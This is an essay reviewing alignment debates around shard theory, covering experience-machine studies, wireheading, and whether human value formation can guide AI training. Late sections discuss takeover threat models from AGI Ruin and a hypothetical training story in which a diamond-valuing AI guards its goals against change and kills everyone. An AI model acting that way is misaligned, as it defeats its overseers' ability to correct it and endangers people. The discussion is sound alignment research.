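Social drives are the hardest test for any such division, because no sense organ detects that a friend is happy or that a stranger disapproves. Pope and Turner suggest that an innate circuit might respond to smiles. The commenter who proposed the explanation of imprinting listed more signs, including tone of voice, laughter and pupil size. If innate circuits respond to such signs, a child could learn a concept of other people's feelings that is connected to reward from the beginning. The child could then use the same concept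 to imagine how someone would feel, and respond to the imagined feeling too.

This is plausible, since people do display their feelings in their faces and voices. But people often have social feelings when there is no face to see or voice to hear. Pope and Turner give the example of someone who is later embarrassed about a drunken text message. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for text messages, and the sender may be alone in a room with a phone. Pope and Turner write that they don't really understand how the brain produces the penalty.

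## Do people value the world itself, and do their values survive changes of belief?

Turner's contrast between people and AIXI relies on two claims about people. The first is that they care about latent objects, such as dogs, whereas AIXI's goal depends only on its percepts. The second is that they keep caring about these objects when their understanding of the world changes. The evidence supports the first claim, though people care less about reality than philosophers used to assume. The second claim holds in easy cases, but there is much less evidence about hard ones.

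### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and believe that everything was really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. He used the example to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, because a hedonist seems to have no reason to refuse.

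AIXI would plug into the machine as soon as it expected more reward inside than outside, just as it would use Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick's description rules out, such as worrying that the machine might break down.

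De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all their lives and could now leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

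De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias, and his later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), still uses it to explain the refusals. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments that show this bias. Students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About half should have wanted the other prize, but only about 10% swapped.

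De Brigard's own results are weaker evidence. He had only 24 students for each version, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The prison result is also poor evidence about familiarity, because prison is unpleasant as well as unfamiliar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* nevertheless gives 13% as the result of reversing the question.

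### How much is familiarity?

Weijers tried to remove the distractions from Nozick's question one at a time. In his final version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for good. *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of conference slides by Weijers, lists how much each change added to the share of people who chose the machine.

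| Change to the question | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Wording that removes irrelevant worries | 16 percentage points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| The stranger has already spent half his life in the machine | 12 points |

Together these changes raised the share from 16% to about 55%. The last change deals directly with familiarity. Choosing for a stranger should also weaken the effect of people's attachment to their own lives, so familiarity seems to explain between 12 and 24 points of the roughly 40-point increase. Weijers's rough guess was 25.

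Even with these changes, the choice doesn't cleanly test whether reality matters, because Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable. Someone could value reality and still think he should give it up for so much extra pleasure. So in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made Boris's two possible lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

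The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Rowland's study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. The complaint is fair, but indifferent people should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. The more serious limitation is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone who thought it might matter very slightly would have chosen it. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, and Weijers's shows that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

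### What people would miss

Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. Their choice to stay might therefore reflect attachment to particular people rather than a preference for the familiar. De Brigard's cases also leave it unclear whether the people inside the machine have minds of their own. If they do, staying for their sake still means valuing something beyond one's own experience.

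Weijers tested the importance of relationships in 2018. In one version, 42% of 140 Americans said that they should accept a permanent place in a machine. In another, all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines and could never be contacted again, but the user's machine would provide improved copies of them. In that version, 68% of 101 people said that they should accept. With the real friends and relatives gone, the share who refused fell by nearly half, from 58% to 32%.

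This supports Turner's first claim better than Nozick's original case does. Most people care about a brother or a dog rather than "reality" in the abstract, which is what Turner meant by valuing latent objects. Another possible explanation is that if everyone I trusted had chosen the machine, I might reasonably conclude that it was a good choice.

*Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) reports that 29% of participants accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would make them feel good without changing their perception of the world. Many of those who refuse the machine therefore seem not to object to artificial pleasure itself. They may object to losing contact with the world, or just to the tank and the electrodes.

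People's answers are also inconsistent. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, discusses evidence that some people who would refuse the machine themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. He found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people. So the percentages are a poor guide to how strongly people value reality.

Even if familiarity explained every refusal, people still wouldn't look much like AIXI. AIXI has no attachment to a familiar life and would stay only if it expected more reward by staying.

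### Two buttons and a dog

A commenter on Turner's July 2022 essay suggested a simpler case with two buttons. One makes your dog sad but makes you believe it is happy, and the other makes your dog happy but makes you believe it is sad. The commenter assumed you would press the button that makes the dog happy, which seems to show that you value the dog more than your beliefs about it.

The same commenter then replied that when you choose, you can't consult the dog's actual future happiness. You can only compare your present estimates of how happy the dog will be and how happy you will believe it is. On this view, your choice shows only that you value the first estimate more than the second.

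That is true, but every agent has to act on what it currently believes. Agents differ in what they estimate. AIXI estimates its future reward, so it would choose the belief that the dog was happy over a happy dog if the belief brought more reward. Mennen's version, which scores hypotheses about the world, would choose the happy dog if it could find the dog in its hypotheses. A person who makes the dog happy therefore differs from AIXI even if the reply is correct.

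People make similar choices in real life. Parents buy life insurance that will pay out only after they die. Few parents would agree to buy a cheaper forged policy and have their memory of the forgery erased, even though it would give them the same peace of mind. This counts against the hedonist explanation that peace of mind is what they are buying.

Another commenter thought that any agent that plans with a model of the world comes to care about real objects almost automatically, which would make this fact about people less remarkable than Turner suggested. The reply was that nobody knew how to make such an agent fill the world with diamonds, even with unlimited computing power. Both points may be right, since planning with a model doesn't by itself tie the agent's goal to the right thing in the model.

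### People who seek the signal

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. Some that could eat for only a short period each day pressed the lever instead of eating and starved. This is very close to wireheading, because the current gave the rats nothing they needed.

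A few people have had the same opportunity. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains, in experiments that would be hard to defend today. One young man pressed the button that stimulated his brain more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when Heath's team took it away. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

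Her neglect of her family is good evidence that a strong enough signal can overwhelm what a person cares about. Her begging is evidence that the signal didn't erase her other values, since an agent that wanted only reward would never ask anyone to hide its source. Pope and Turner's theory is consistent with both, because each use would strengthen her desire for the next without removing her older values. But these patients received their electrodes as medical treatment, so their cases can't show whether many people would refuse an electrode that offered only pleasure, as the theory also predicts.

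The patients may not have been seeking pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that wanting and liking depend on partly different brain systems, and that this kind of stimulation may produce strong craving with little enjoyment. If he is right, the button was more like a way of creating a new desire than like AIXI's reward.

Addiction provides evidence from far more people. In the early 1990s, a survey of about 8,000 Americans asked which drugs they had used and whether they had ever become dependent. James Anthony and colleagues calculated these shares:

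| Drug | Share of people who had ever used it who became dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

Most people who tried each drug did not become dependent on it, but this is compatible with both views of people and does not show that most would resist wireheading. Many users try a drug only a few times, and the people who try heroin are not a random sample. Drugs are also a poor substitute for control of a reward signal. They are expensive, their effects weaken with use, and they can ruin a person's health, so even a far-sighted reward maximiser might avoid them.

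The survey does count against the simpler idea that exposure to a strong artificial reward is enough to replace a person's other goals. So does the sociologist Lee Robins's study of American soldiers returning from Vietnam. About one in five had been addicted to narcotics there, but only about 5% of those became addicted again in their first year at home. This fits the view that human desires depend heavily on context, though the study can't separate the effect of returning to families and jobs from the effect of heroin being harder to get at home.

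### Easy changes of belief

Turner's second claim is that people's values survive ontology shifts. Besides the physicists who still care about their friends, he mentioned children, who still care about animals after learning that animals are made of cells. His diamond-seeking agent, by contrast, lost its goal when its model of physics changed.

The observations are surely correct, but they are easy tests of whether values survive a change of belief. A child recognises a rabbit by its shape and movements, and learning that rabbits are made of cells changes neither. People don't recognise their friends by their atoms either. In these cases the new theory adds a level of detail below the thing the person cares about. People seem to have the kind of multi-level world model that the Arbital entry on ontology identification said nobody could yet describe formally. That model is worth understanding,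 but these cases don't show what people do when they stop believing that the thing they care about exists.

A commenter on Turner's examples proposed a simpler explanation for why human values are stable. People like sweet things because they have a sweetness detector, which works the same way whatever they believe about sugar. The commenter saw no reason a designer couldn't give Turner's diamond-seeking agent a diamond detector. Turner replied that the agent would still lack credit assignment.

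Both points have some merit. A fixed detector could keep retraining a person's values after any change in their theory of the world, which no utility function over atoms can do. But an agent whose goal was to activate the detector would have a reason to fool it. To produce values like a human's, the detector would have to shape the agent's goals without its activation becoming the goal.

### Harder changes of belief

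Losing religious faith is closer to what happens to the diamond-seeking agent. Someone who has tried all their life to please God comes to believe that God doesn't exist. If pleasing God were their whole utility function, every plan would now score zero.

Few people become indifferent to everything when their beliefs change. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. On many measures, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups. In data from New Zealand, people who had given up their religion were still relatively likely to volunteer. The researchers call this "religious residue".

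The residue could have several causes. Former believers often keep the same friends and habits, and they weren't randomly assigned to lose their faith. Their kindness may also never have depended on belief in God. If so, these people had many separate values, most of which didn't refer to God, rather than one goal that they translated into a new model of the world. The wish to please God has no obvious new object and may fade.

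Many Buddhists hold that there is no lasting self, and that accepting this should reduce the fear of death. But when Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan Buddhist monks with several other groups, including Hindus and Americans, the monks reported the greatest fear of death. They were also the least willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer. By contrast, the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that he cared less about his own death, and more about other people, after he came to believe that personal identity was less deep than he had thought.

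The monks still cared about themselves after officially accepting that there is no self. This value was remarkably stable, but that isn't obviously a success. Turner admired people for keeping their values attached to the right things, whereas the monks seem to have kept a value that, according to their own philosophy, has nothing to attach to. They may also never have fully believed the doctrine. People can sincerely describe the world one way and plan as if it were another, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has gone through an ontology shift at all. This difficulty doesn't arise for AIXI because it has only one set of beliefs.

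Experiments on free will have the same weakness. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. Oliver Genschow and colleagues later combined 145 experiments that had tried to change people's belief in free will. The experiments weakened the belief somewhat, but there was little evidence that this changed behaviour. Reading a short passage is unlikely to change anyone's values anyway, so this is weak evidence that values are stable.

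When people change their beliefs about which beings have minds, they ought to change how they treat those beings. Someone who cares about suffering and learns that fish feel pain has a reason to stop fishing. They keep the same value and apply it to more animals. But how people treat animals can also affect what they believe about them. Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave people either dried beef or nuts to eat, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef expressed concern for fewer animals and thought that a cow deserved less moral consideration. In related experiments, people who expected to eat meat attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from. People can therefore avoid a conflict between their values and their beliefs by changing the beliefs. AIXI can't do this, because its goal doesn't affect the probabilities it assigns.

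### Are the values stable, or only the label?

One critic of Turner's essay denied that human values are especially stable. The critic thought that people have limited abilities and call whatever stays constant within those limits their values. On this view, if people could redesign themselves and become much more intelligent, different parts of them would stay constant, and might include little of what they now care about.

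Turner imagined having pills that could change his values in any way, and understanding what each would do. He asked whether the critic expected him to choose one that made him want something completely different. The critic conceded that this was the wrong way to put the point and gave a historical example. People once had a bundle of desires that included having children and enjoying sex. Contraception separated the two, and many people kept the desire for sex without the desire for children. They now tend to think that their true values survived, but people surveyed before contraception might have given very mixed answers, and some still disagree. Turner replied that the two desires probably came from different past rewards, so nothing had gone wrong with either.

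The pill question is a good test of whether people would deliberately abandon their values, and I suspect most would not. Contraception shows how values can drift without anyone deciding to abandon them.

 

Researchers can test the complaint about labels by asking people the same questions about what they value before and after their beliefs change. The New Zealand data on volunteering come close to this. They suggest that some values do persist, since the researchers, not the people who lost their faith, chose the measure. The complaint about limited powers is much harder to test, because all the evidence comes from people who could not rewrite their own desires, and a single electrode was enough to disrupt one patient's priorities.

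Another commenter objected to the diamond example, saying they knew of nobody who valued diamonds as defined by their chemistry. The commenter said people want diamonds as symbols of wealth, largely because of clever marketing. Turner answered that he felt a weak attraction to diamonds himself and had never claimed that anyone was born with it. Others pointed out that the argument works equally well with dogs or relatives in place of diamonds. Turner had by then come to think the exact chemical definition of diamond was a distraction.

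The commenter was right that a laboratory-grown diamond has the same structure as a mined one, but many buyers will pay far more for the mined stone. They also value its origin, its price and what it shows about the person who gave it. No human is known to have the goal that Yudkowsky gave his diamond maximiser.

Using dogs as the example instead saves Turner's claim that people care about things in the world, but it also changes the task. A dog lover has never had to decide exactly which arrangements of matter count as a dog, and can settle borderline cases as they come up. Human values may survive new theories partly because they were never precise enough for the theories to contradict.

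## What does a solution found in people show about the alignment problem?

Turner's argument from people to AI has four premises, which he gave partly in his essay of July 2022 and partly in the comments below it:

- Some minds value real things, such as dogs or diamonds.
- Some causal process made them value those things.
- A process that certainly exists is a better lead than a speculative formalism.
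- The first AI systems with general, human-level abilities will acquire their values more as people do than as AIXItl would.

He concluded that alignment researchers should learn how people come to value things before trying to give a variant of AIXI a goal.

The first two premises are fairly safe. Most people care about particular people and animals as well as their own experiences, and whatever they care about, something caused it. But the second premise doesn't establish much by itself, since earthquakes have causes too and nobody can predict them. The argument works only if researchers can find the cause and reuse it. One commenter had never seen a step-by-step mechanical explanation of anything in human psychology. Turner granted that people might be too hard to understand in the ways that matter for alignment. If so, he would return to studying them after every major advance in machine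 learning, in case it had made the task easier. He added that researchers have plenty of time to study people but may not get much time to study human-level AI before something more capable replaces it.

### The lost phone and the alien computers

Turner illustrated the third premise with an example. You tell a friend you have lost your phone, and the friend suggests looking at an exact latitude and longitude. When you ask why, the friend says the place seemed promising and is at least on land.

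The friend has some evidence, but far too little to pick out one square metre. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so that would take about 49 bits of information, with each bit halving the number of candidates. Land makes up about 29% of the surface, so ruling out the oceans provides fewer than 2 of those bits. Turner said he was exaggerating, but that it felt like this to him when writers went straight from "build an AI that cares about diamonds" to utility functions that search the programs in AIXI-tl. The risk of exploitation gave them some reason to think about utility functions, but not enough to single out such a specific question.

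Turner made the same complaint about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which an AI tries to work out a person's goal and help achieve it. Researchers had asked whether an AI built on this model would accept correction. He thought they should have started by asking why people sometimes help one another. He also criticized his own 2018 proposal for an AI that would simulate the ways its designers might have got it wrong and avoid plans that turned out badly in most of them. It hadn't occurred to him to ask how anyone comes to want to be helpful or to accept correction.

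bmk agreed that brains are worth studying, but denied that the formal questions came from nowhere. In bmk's view, some lines of reasoning about alignment lead naturally to ontology identification as a subproblem. Another commenter thought that a method for keeping AIXI-tl's goal on diamonds through a change of physics might carry over to other designs. The comparison with the phone is unfair in this respect. Coordinates that are a kilometre off are useless for finding a phone, but a formalism that is somewhat wrong can still teach people something. In his later note, Turner said that the essay wasn't an argument against ontology identification in general, though he still found it unattractive in some ways.

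In Turner's second illustration, an alien visits and says that its species solved alignment a while ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, possibly with something like reinforcement learning. The rewards were crude, such as a circuit that responds when the sensors detect a certain carbohydrate. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for more intelligent machines, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers, which are people, for inspection. Turner thought that many alignment researchers would then have to make it their top priority to find out how the aliens had got so far.

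One sceptic compared this to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a wealth of untapped energy, which would be true, but the energy would be untapped because nobody knew how to extract it. A supporter replied that physicists had tried hard to harness nuclear energy, whereas hardly anyone in alignment had tried to learn from how human values form.

Several people in the discussion compared studying human values to the study of birds by the inventors of aircraft. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. Other designers expected to steer a level craft with a rudder, like a ship. The Wrights wanted to bank into a turn, and found a way to do it when Wilbur idly twisted a cardboard box. There is some dispute about how much the brothers learned from birds, but the precedent still favours Turner. The Wrights needed a principle they could separate from the bird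 and test, without copying its feathers or flapping. The same aerodynamics support aircraft that lift far more than any bird can. In people, the best candidate for such a principle is credit assignment, though experiments have tested it much more thoroughly on simple rewards like juice than on values like friendship.

### How far people should change the odds

Turner mainly wanted clues about how values form. People might also be evidence about how hard the alignment problem is, and Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate the strength of that evidence.

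Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that value specification is easy for any learner and a 75% chance that it is hard. The researcher then considers that people seem to have solved it. The chance of finding a solution in people was 90% if the problem is easy and 30% if it is hard. Multiplying each chance by its starting probability gives 0.225 in both cases (0.25 × 0.9 and 0.75 × 0.3), so the probability that the problem is easy rises to 50%.

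That would be a big change of mind from one observation, but its size depends entirely on the ratio between the two chances, as the table shows for the same starting point.

| Chance of a human solution if the problem is easy | Chance if it is hard | Probability that it is easy, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% |

The researcher learns nothing in the last row, which applies if intelligent animals were bound to end up valuing something in the world, however hard it is to give a learner a chosen goal. This is quite plausible, because an animal that cared only about its own internal signals would leave few descendants once it found an easier way to trigger them. There is also a selection effect, because creatures that cared about nothing outside themselves would probably not be discussing the question.

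*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) treats each of the billions of people alive as a separate piece of evidence, since their brains, innate rewards and upbringings all differ somewhat. A second human solution would raise the researcher's 50% to 75% if it were independent of the first, and a few more independent solutions would make the easy hypothesis nearly certain. But human solutions aren't independent, because people all have almost the same kind of brain. Billions of people provide excellent evidence about how differences in experience affect what someone values, but they are close to a single case when the question is whether a learner can come to value the world at all.

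### Some value or a chosen value

The calculation also depends on what counts as a human solution. People come to value some things in the world, but value specification requires a value that someone chose beforehand.

Yudkowsky made this distinction a month before Turner's essay, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He accepted that people ended up caring at least partly about their surroundings, but he thought this happened by accident. He argued that nobody knows how to use rewards or other training signals to make a mind care about a particular thing in its environment. A woman who loves dogs isn't a counterexample, because nobody designed her to love dogs.

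Turner agreed with much of this. He told bmk that getting an agent to care about some parts of reality wasn't a problem, since he expected it to happen by default. But getting it to care about specific things seemed important to him, because the designer would have to know how external training signals produce goals inside the agent. He wanted to understand this well enough to build an AI that made diamonds, then adjust the process to get one that pressed green buttons forever. He and Yudkowsky agreed about what people had achieved but disagreed about how much a designer could learn from it.

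The alien story makes the human achievement look greater than it was. Turner acknowledged in a footnote that the aliens seem to have aligned some of their computers on purpose, which evolution did not do with people, but he thought this didn't affect the main point. He was right as far as finding clues is concerned, since the computers would be just as worth studying either way. But it matters a great deal to whether they are a solution, because aliens who aimed at a value and hit it must have had a method for choosing values. There may be no such method to rediscover if they merely trained billions of computers and found all sorts of values in them.

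People's attempts to instil chosen values in one another would be more direct evidence, but their results are mixed. Children often adopt their parents' religion, but many abandon it. The diamond trade succeeded in making people want diamonds, though mainly as status symbols. In a discussion of Pope's ideas, one participant gave the example of a gay man who grows up among people hostile to homosexuality. After a few bad experiences, he learns to present himself as heterosexual until he can leave. The people around him have changed his behaviour but can't tell that his desires are the same.

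Pope answered that rewards and values are related in a predictable way, even though people don't simply value reward. For example, someone who grew up enjoying playing with dogs probably doesn't want a future without them. If the relationship were predictable enough, a designer could work backwards from a desired value to the rewards that would produce it. But the prediction about dogs is loose, and alignment may need much more precise predictions.

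### Good enough for people

In bmk's view, people get by with crude methods that work often enough, whereas alignment researchers want something airtight. Turner wasn't sure that "airtight" was a useful aim. He suspected that people demanded it because they didn't yet understand how alignment works.

The difference between a typical case and the worst case grows with the number of options an agent considers. Suppose a person's feelings about possible plans are a good guide to what they value, except that one plan in a million would be a disaster yet feels better than all the others. Someone who considers ten plans has about a 0.001% chance of finding such a plan. A machine with exactly the same feelings that considers ten million plans can expect to find about ten, and because it picks the plan that feels best, it will almost certainly choose a disaster.

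This assumes that the machine considers plans indiscriminately and accepts its own rating of each, which Turner denied. When he wants to spend time with friends, for example, he could search for the plan that his future self would rate most highly as time with friends, but that plan would probably be some kind of daydream. He doesn't search for it because he can see in advance that he wouldn't be with his friends. He thought an agent with human-like values would avoid fooling itself for the same reason.

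That is a good answer when the agent can see that a plan would fool it. It helps less when the agent mistakes a bad plan for a good one, and a wider search also turns up more plans of this kind. Turner accepted that agents would sometimes make this mistake, but didn't expect it to be severe. How severe it would be depends on how the agent comes up with plans, and the example of the friends doesn't settle that.

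*AGI Ruin* adds that nobody can safely practise on the dangerous cases. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to do serious harm, and hope that what it learned still holds once it is stronger. One participant in a later discussion found the human record on this encouraging, because people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food as their distant ancestors did, despite lapses such as drugs and sweets. But they also gave a rough calculation of why that might not be enough. If an AI kept 95% of its goals each time it redesigned itself, it would have 0.95¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 0.6%, after a hundred redesigns.

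People can make do with a method that works often enough, partly because their failures usually stay small. Other people notice, object and step in. There would be no such protection against a mind that nobody could stop.

### Kindness among equals

A commenter on Turner's essay suspected that people are kind to one another largely because none of them is much stronger than the rest. People treat animals, which can't retaliate, much worse. The commenter wouldn't expect much kindness from someone who had always held complete power and had learned that they could end any dispute by destroying the other side. An advanced AI could be in a similar position.

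The defenders pointed out that people vary enormously in how they treat the weak, and that some vegans care a great deal about animals that can do nothing for them. They argued that researchers could study what made these exceptions different, and would only have to build one such mind, which is much easier than reforming a whole population. One defender added that nobody can say whether a mechanism would still work in a far more powerful mind until they understand it in detail. This objection applies equally to people who say the mechanism would work.

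The vegans show that concern for the weak doesn't need an immediate return, but not that it survives absolute power, because they live under laws and among neighbours like everyone else. Pope thought dogs would be safe if a dog lover became extremely powerful, although he expected many people to ruin themselves by careless changes to their own minds. One speaker in *Dialogue*, a more recent online conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept, is more pessimistic, holding that human morals fail badly outside everyday experience and that people don't know what a being with power over everyone else ought to do.

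A commenter on *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* accepted that human morality developed while individuals had little power, but argued that moral concern, unlike plain selfishness, can come to dominate whole societies because it helps people act together. The commenter thought that the motives behind an AI takeover might similarly be the ones that helped AI systems cooperate, which needn't include any concern for people.

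This objection is about kindness, so it is a good reason not to treat people as a model of a safe AI. But it doesn't much affect Turner's use of people to study how a mind comes to value anything in particular. A diamond collector who gained absolute power would presumably still want diamonds, though they might have fewer reasons to get them only by buying them.

### What evolution managed

Some critics thought that human values depend on fine tuning that AI developers can't repeat. In their view, people's drives balance one another because evolution adjusted them over a very long time, through millions or billions of trials in which no individual failure threatened the world.

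Turner replied that by this reasoning aeroplanes couldn't work, since nobody bred them for flight. Evolution explains why people have their learning process but not how it works, which is what an engineer would copy.

The argument about tuning still holds despite this reply if the process fails when its details change. In another thread, a defender mentioned people who are born blind. They lack every innate reward that depends on sight, and their brains use the visual cortex for other purposes, but they end up with ordinary human values. Evolution is unlikely to have produced a special way to compensate, because blindness was such a severe handicap for their ancestors. This is good evidence that the process doesn't depend on every detail, although blind children still respond to touch, voices, pain and company. Another participant suggested that sociopaths may have different reward circuits,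 and so develop very different values even after a similar upbringing. If that is right, the process can lose a whole sense without much harm but still go badly wrong when a particular social drive is missing, so an engineer would have to know which parts are essential.

The other argument from evolution is that it didn't align people with what it selected for. Natural selection favoured genes that were copied more, yet people don't set out to spread their genes, and they use contraception. *AGI Ruin* presents this as the only known case of an optimising process producing a general intelligence. Yudkowsky takes it as a warning that even very thorough training on a simple target doesn't produce a mind that wants the target.

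Bayes' rule applies in the same way to people's indifference to spreading their genes. Suppose this indifference had a probability of 0.4 if value specification is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. The researcher who began with a 25% probability that it is easy should then drop to about 13%. But Pope argued that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had a concept of it for rewards to strengthen. Since none of them could have come to value it, selection had no variation to work on. If Pope is right, the indifference was almost certain whether the problem is easy or hard, and the researcher should stay at 25%. The human success may also be no evidence of how hard the problem is, because people were bound to come to value something in the world.

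Pope's explanation also implies that designers could instil only values that the learner already has concepts for. That may be fine for valuing diamonds, but a reader asked how it would work for valuing doing what is right, which many people care about even though philosophers can't agree how to define it.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution failed to align humans. It argues that intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes, which is the only thing evolution can be said to measure. If intelligence regularly disconnected a species' behavior from reproduction, the fossil record should contain species that died out soon after becoming intelligent. But the process may not be finished. A reader of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* noted that richer and better educated people tend to have fewer children, and that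 any birth rate below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. If each generation were 70% as large as the last, about 3% of the population would remain after ten generations. Another reader found it more telling that hardly anyone in rich countries gives up having children entirely to get an education.

Yudkowsky also argued from the same history that an AI's abilities may outrun its alignment. Human abilities leapt ahead until people could walk on the Moon, while the link between what people do and reproductive success broke down. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answered that the leap happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, and human abilities grew so fast because culture let people pass on some of what they learned. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* fairly describes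 this as an argument that the history doesn't support anyone's case.

Pope also had a positive reason to compare AI training with a human lifetime rather than with evolution, and it supports Turner's fourth premise. Evolution changes genes, which affect thoughts only by shaping a learning process. Training changes an artificial network directly, much as learning changes a brain. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described shard theory as a perspective built on what these two processes have in common. One critic objected that a child's reward circuits come ready-made, while AI developers have to design a reward system, as evolution in effect did. A defender replied that developers could train a model of human judgements and use it to give the rewards. Turner's premise is in any case only a comparison with AIXItl. An AI could form its values more like a person than like AIXItl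 and still form them very differently from a person.

### Training an AI to make diamonds

Later in 2022, Turner described how someone might use quite ordinary methods to train an AI to value diamonds. He offered it as a plausible story, not a prediction, and made up many of the details. The AI only had to make a great deal of diamond. He thought making as much as possible was an unnatural goal. In his story the AI also kills everyone, which he allowed because the exercise was about instilling a chosen value, not choosing a good one.

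The training has several stages:

1. The AI learns to predict large amounts of text, images and other data, and then to control a robot by imitating people. This gives it a concept of diamonds before anyone rewards it.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. They also show it sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, and penalise it for approaching those.
3. They set it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, and put a diamond at the end of each one.
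4. They offer it gambles. It gets a negative reward for choosing two certain diamonds, and a positive one for choosing a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average.
5. It becomes able to understand its own training. It sees that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes steps to protect that interest.

The second stage relies on credit assignment, as in the example of the child and the dog. "Shiny" should lose strength while "diamond" keeps gaining. Turner thought the AI wouldn't need to be given a definition of diamond. It would aim for typical diamonds, as people do, and borderline cases wouldn't matter much. He hoped to avoid ontology identification this way.

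The trainers' mistakes are a weak point. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 trials at this stage, and thought an occasional accidental reward would do little harm. A critic pointed out that people's mistakes usually follow a pattern that an AI could learn. It would then value whatever makes trainers give a reward, which is the same ambiguity that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne found in rewards generally. Clear examples of diamonds and chairs would keep such mistakes rare, but it is hard to see what would keep them rare when the trainers are rewarding honesty.

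Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He praised the proposal for being concrete but expected it to fail. He argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, and that one trained on tasks that require thought would pick up other goals from them, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. It might also come to value things associated with diamonds, such as glitter, cut stones or being near a diamond. Turner didn't mind the AI having some extra goals. He said the second problem was one of his own main worries, but he expected fairly simple measures to deal with it.

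Soares's most serious objection was about the last stage, when an AI reflects on a mixture of values and has to settle the conflicts among them. The outcome may depend on small details of how it does so. His example was that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care more about victims they can't see, or less about the ones they can. The strength of each feeling beforehand doesn't show which they would choose.

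Turner answered that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds won't choose to become one that doesn't care about them. To illustrate how it might settle a conflict, he imagined that one part of the AI wants to look at a nearby diamond, while another wants to collect 100 more before the chance passes. Collecting them first and looking afterwards satisfies both parts, so both would support changing the AI to do that. He admitted that the subject needed much more work, ideally a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

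Turner's answer assumes that the AI's interest in diamonds is dominant when it begins to reflect. He expects this because diamonds are present in every rewarded task, while chess and mazes appear only in some. But habits of planning and gaining power are also useful in nearly every task, and his own story gives the AI a separate desire for power. One reader thought such values would dominate because they would be most closely tied to the planning the AI uses to reflect. The AI might see its other values the way a person sees an urge to eat ice cream, as something to work around rather than a moral principle.

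Soares also thought that Turner had changed the problem. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had asked for an AI that would definitely pursue one simple thing, because anyone who could build it would have learned how to direct a mind at a target. Soares thought Turner's method would at best give the AI some interest in diamonds, with no guarantee that it would last. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve the original problem, which he considered badly chosen. He said that training a large network was good advice for computer vision, even though the people giving it couldn't explain how the finished network would recognise anything.

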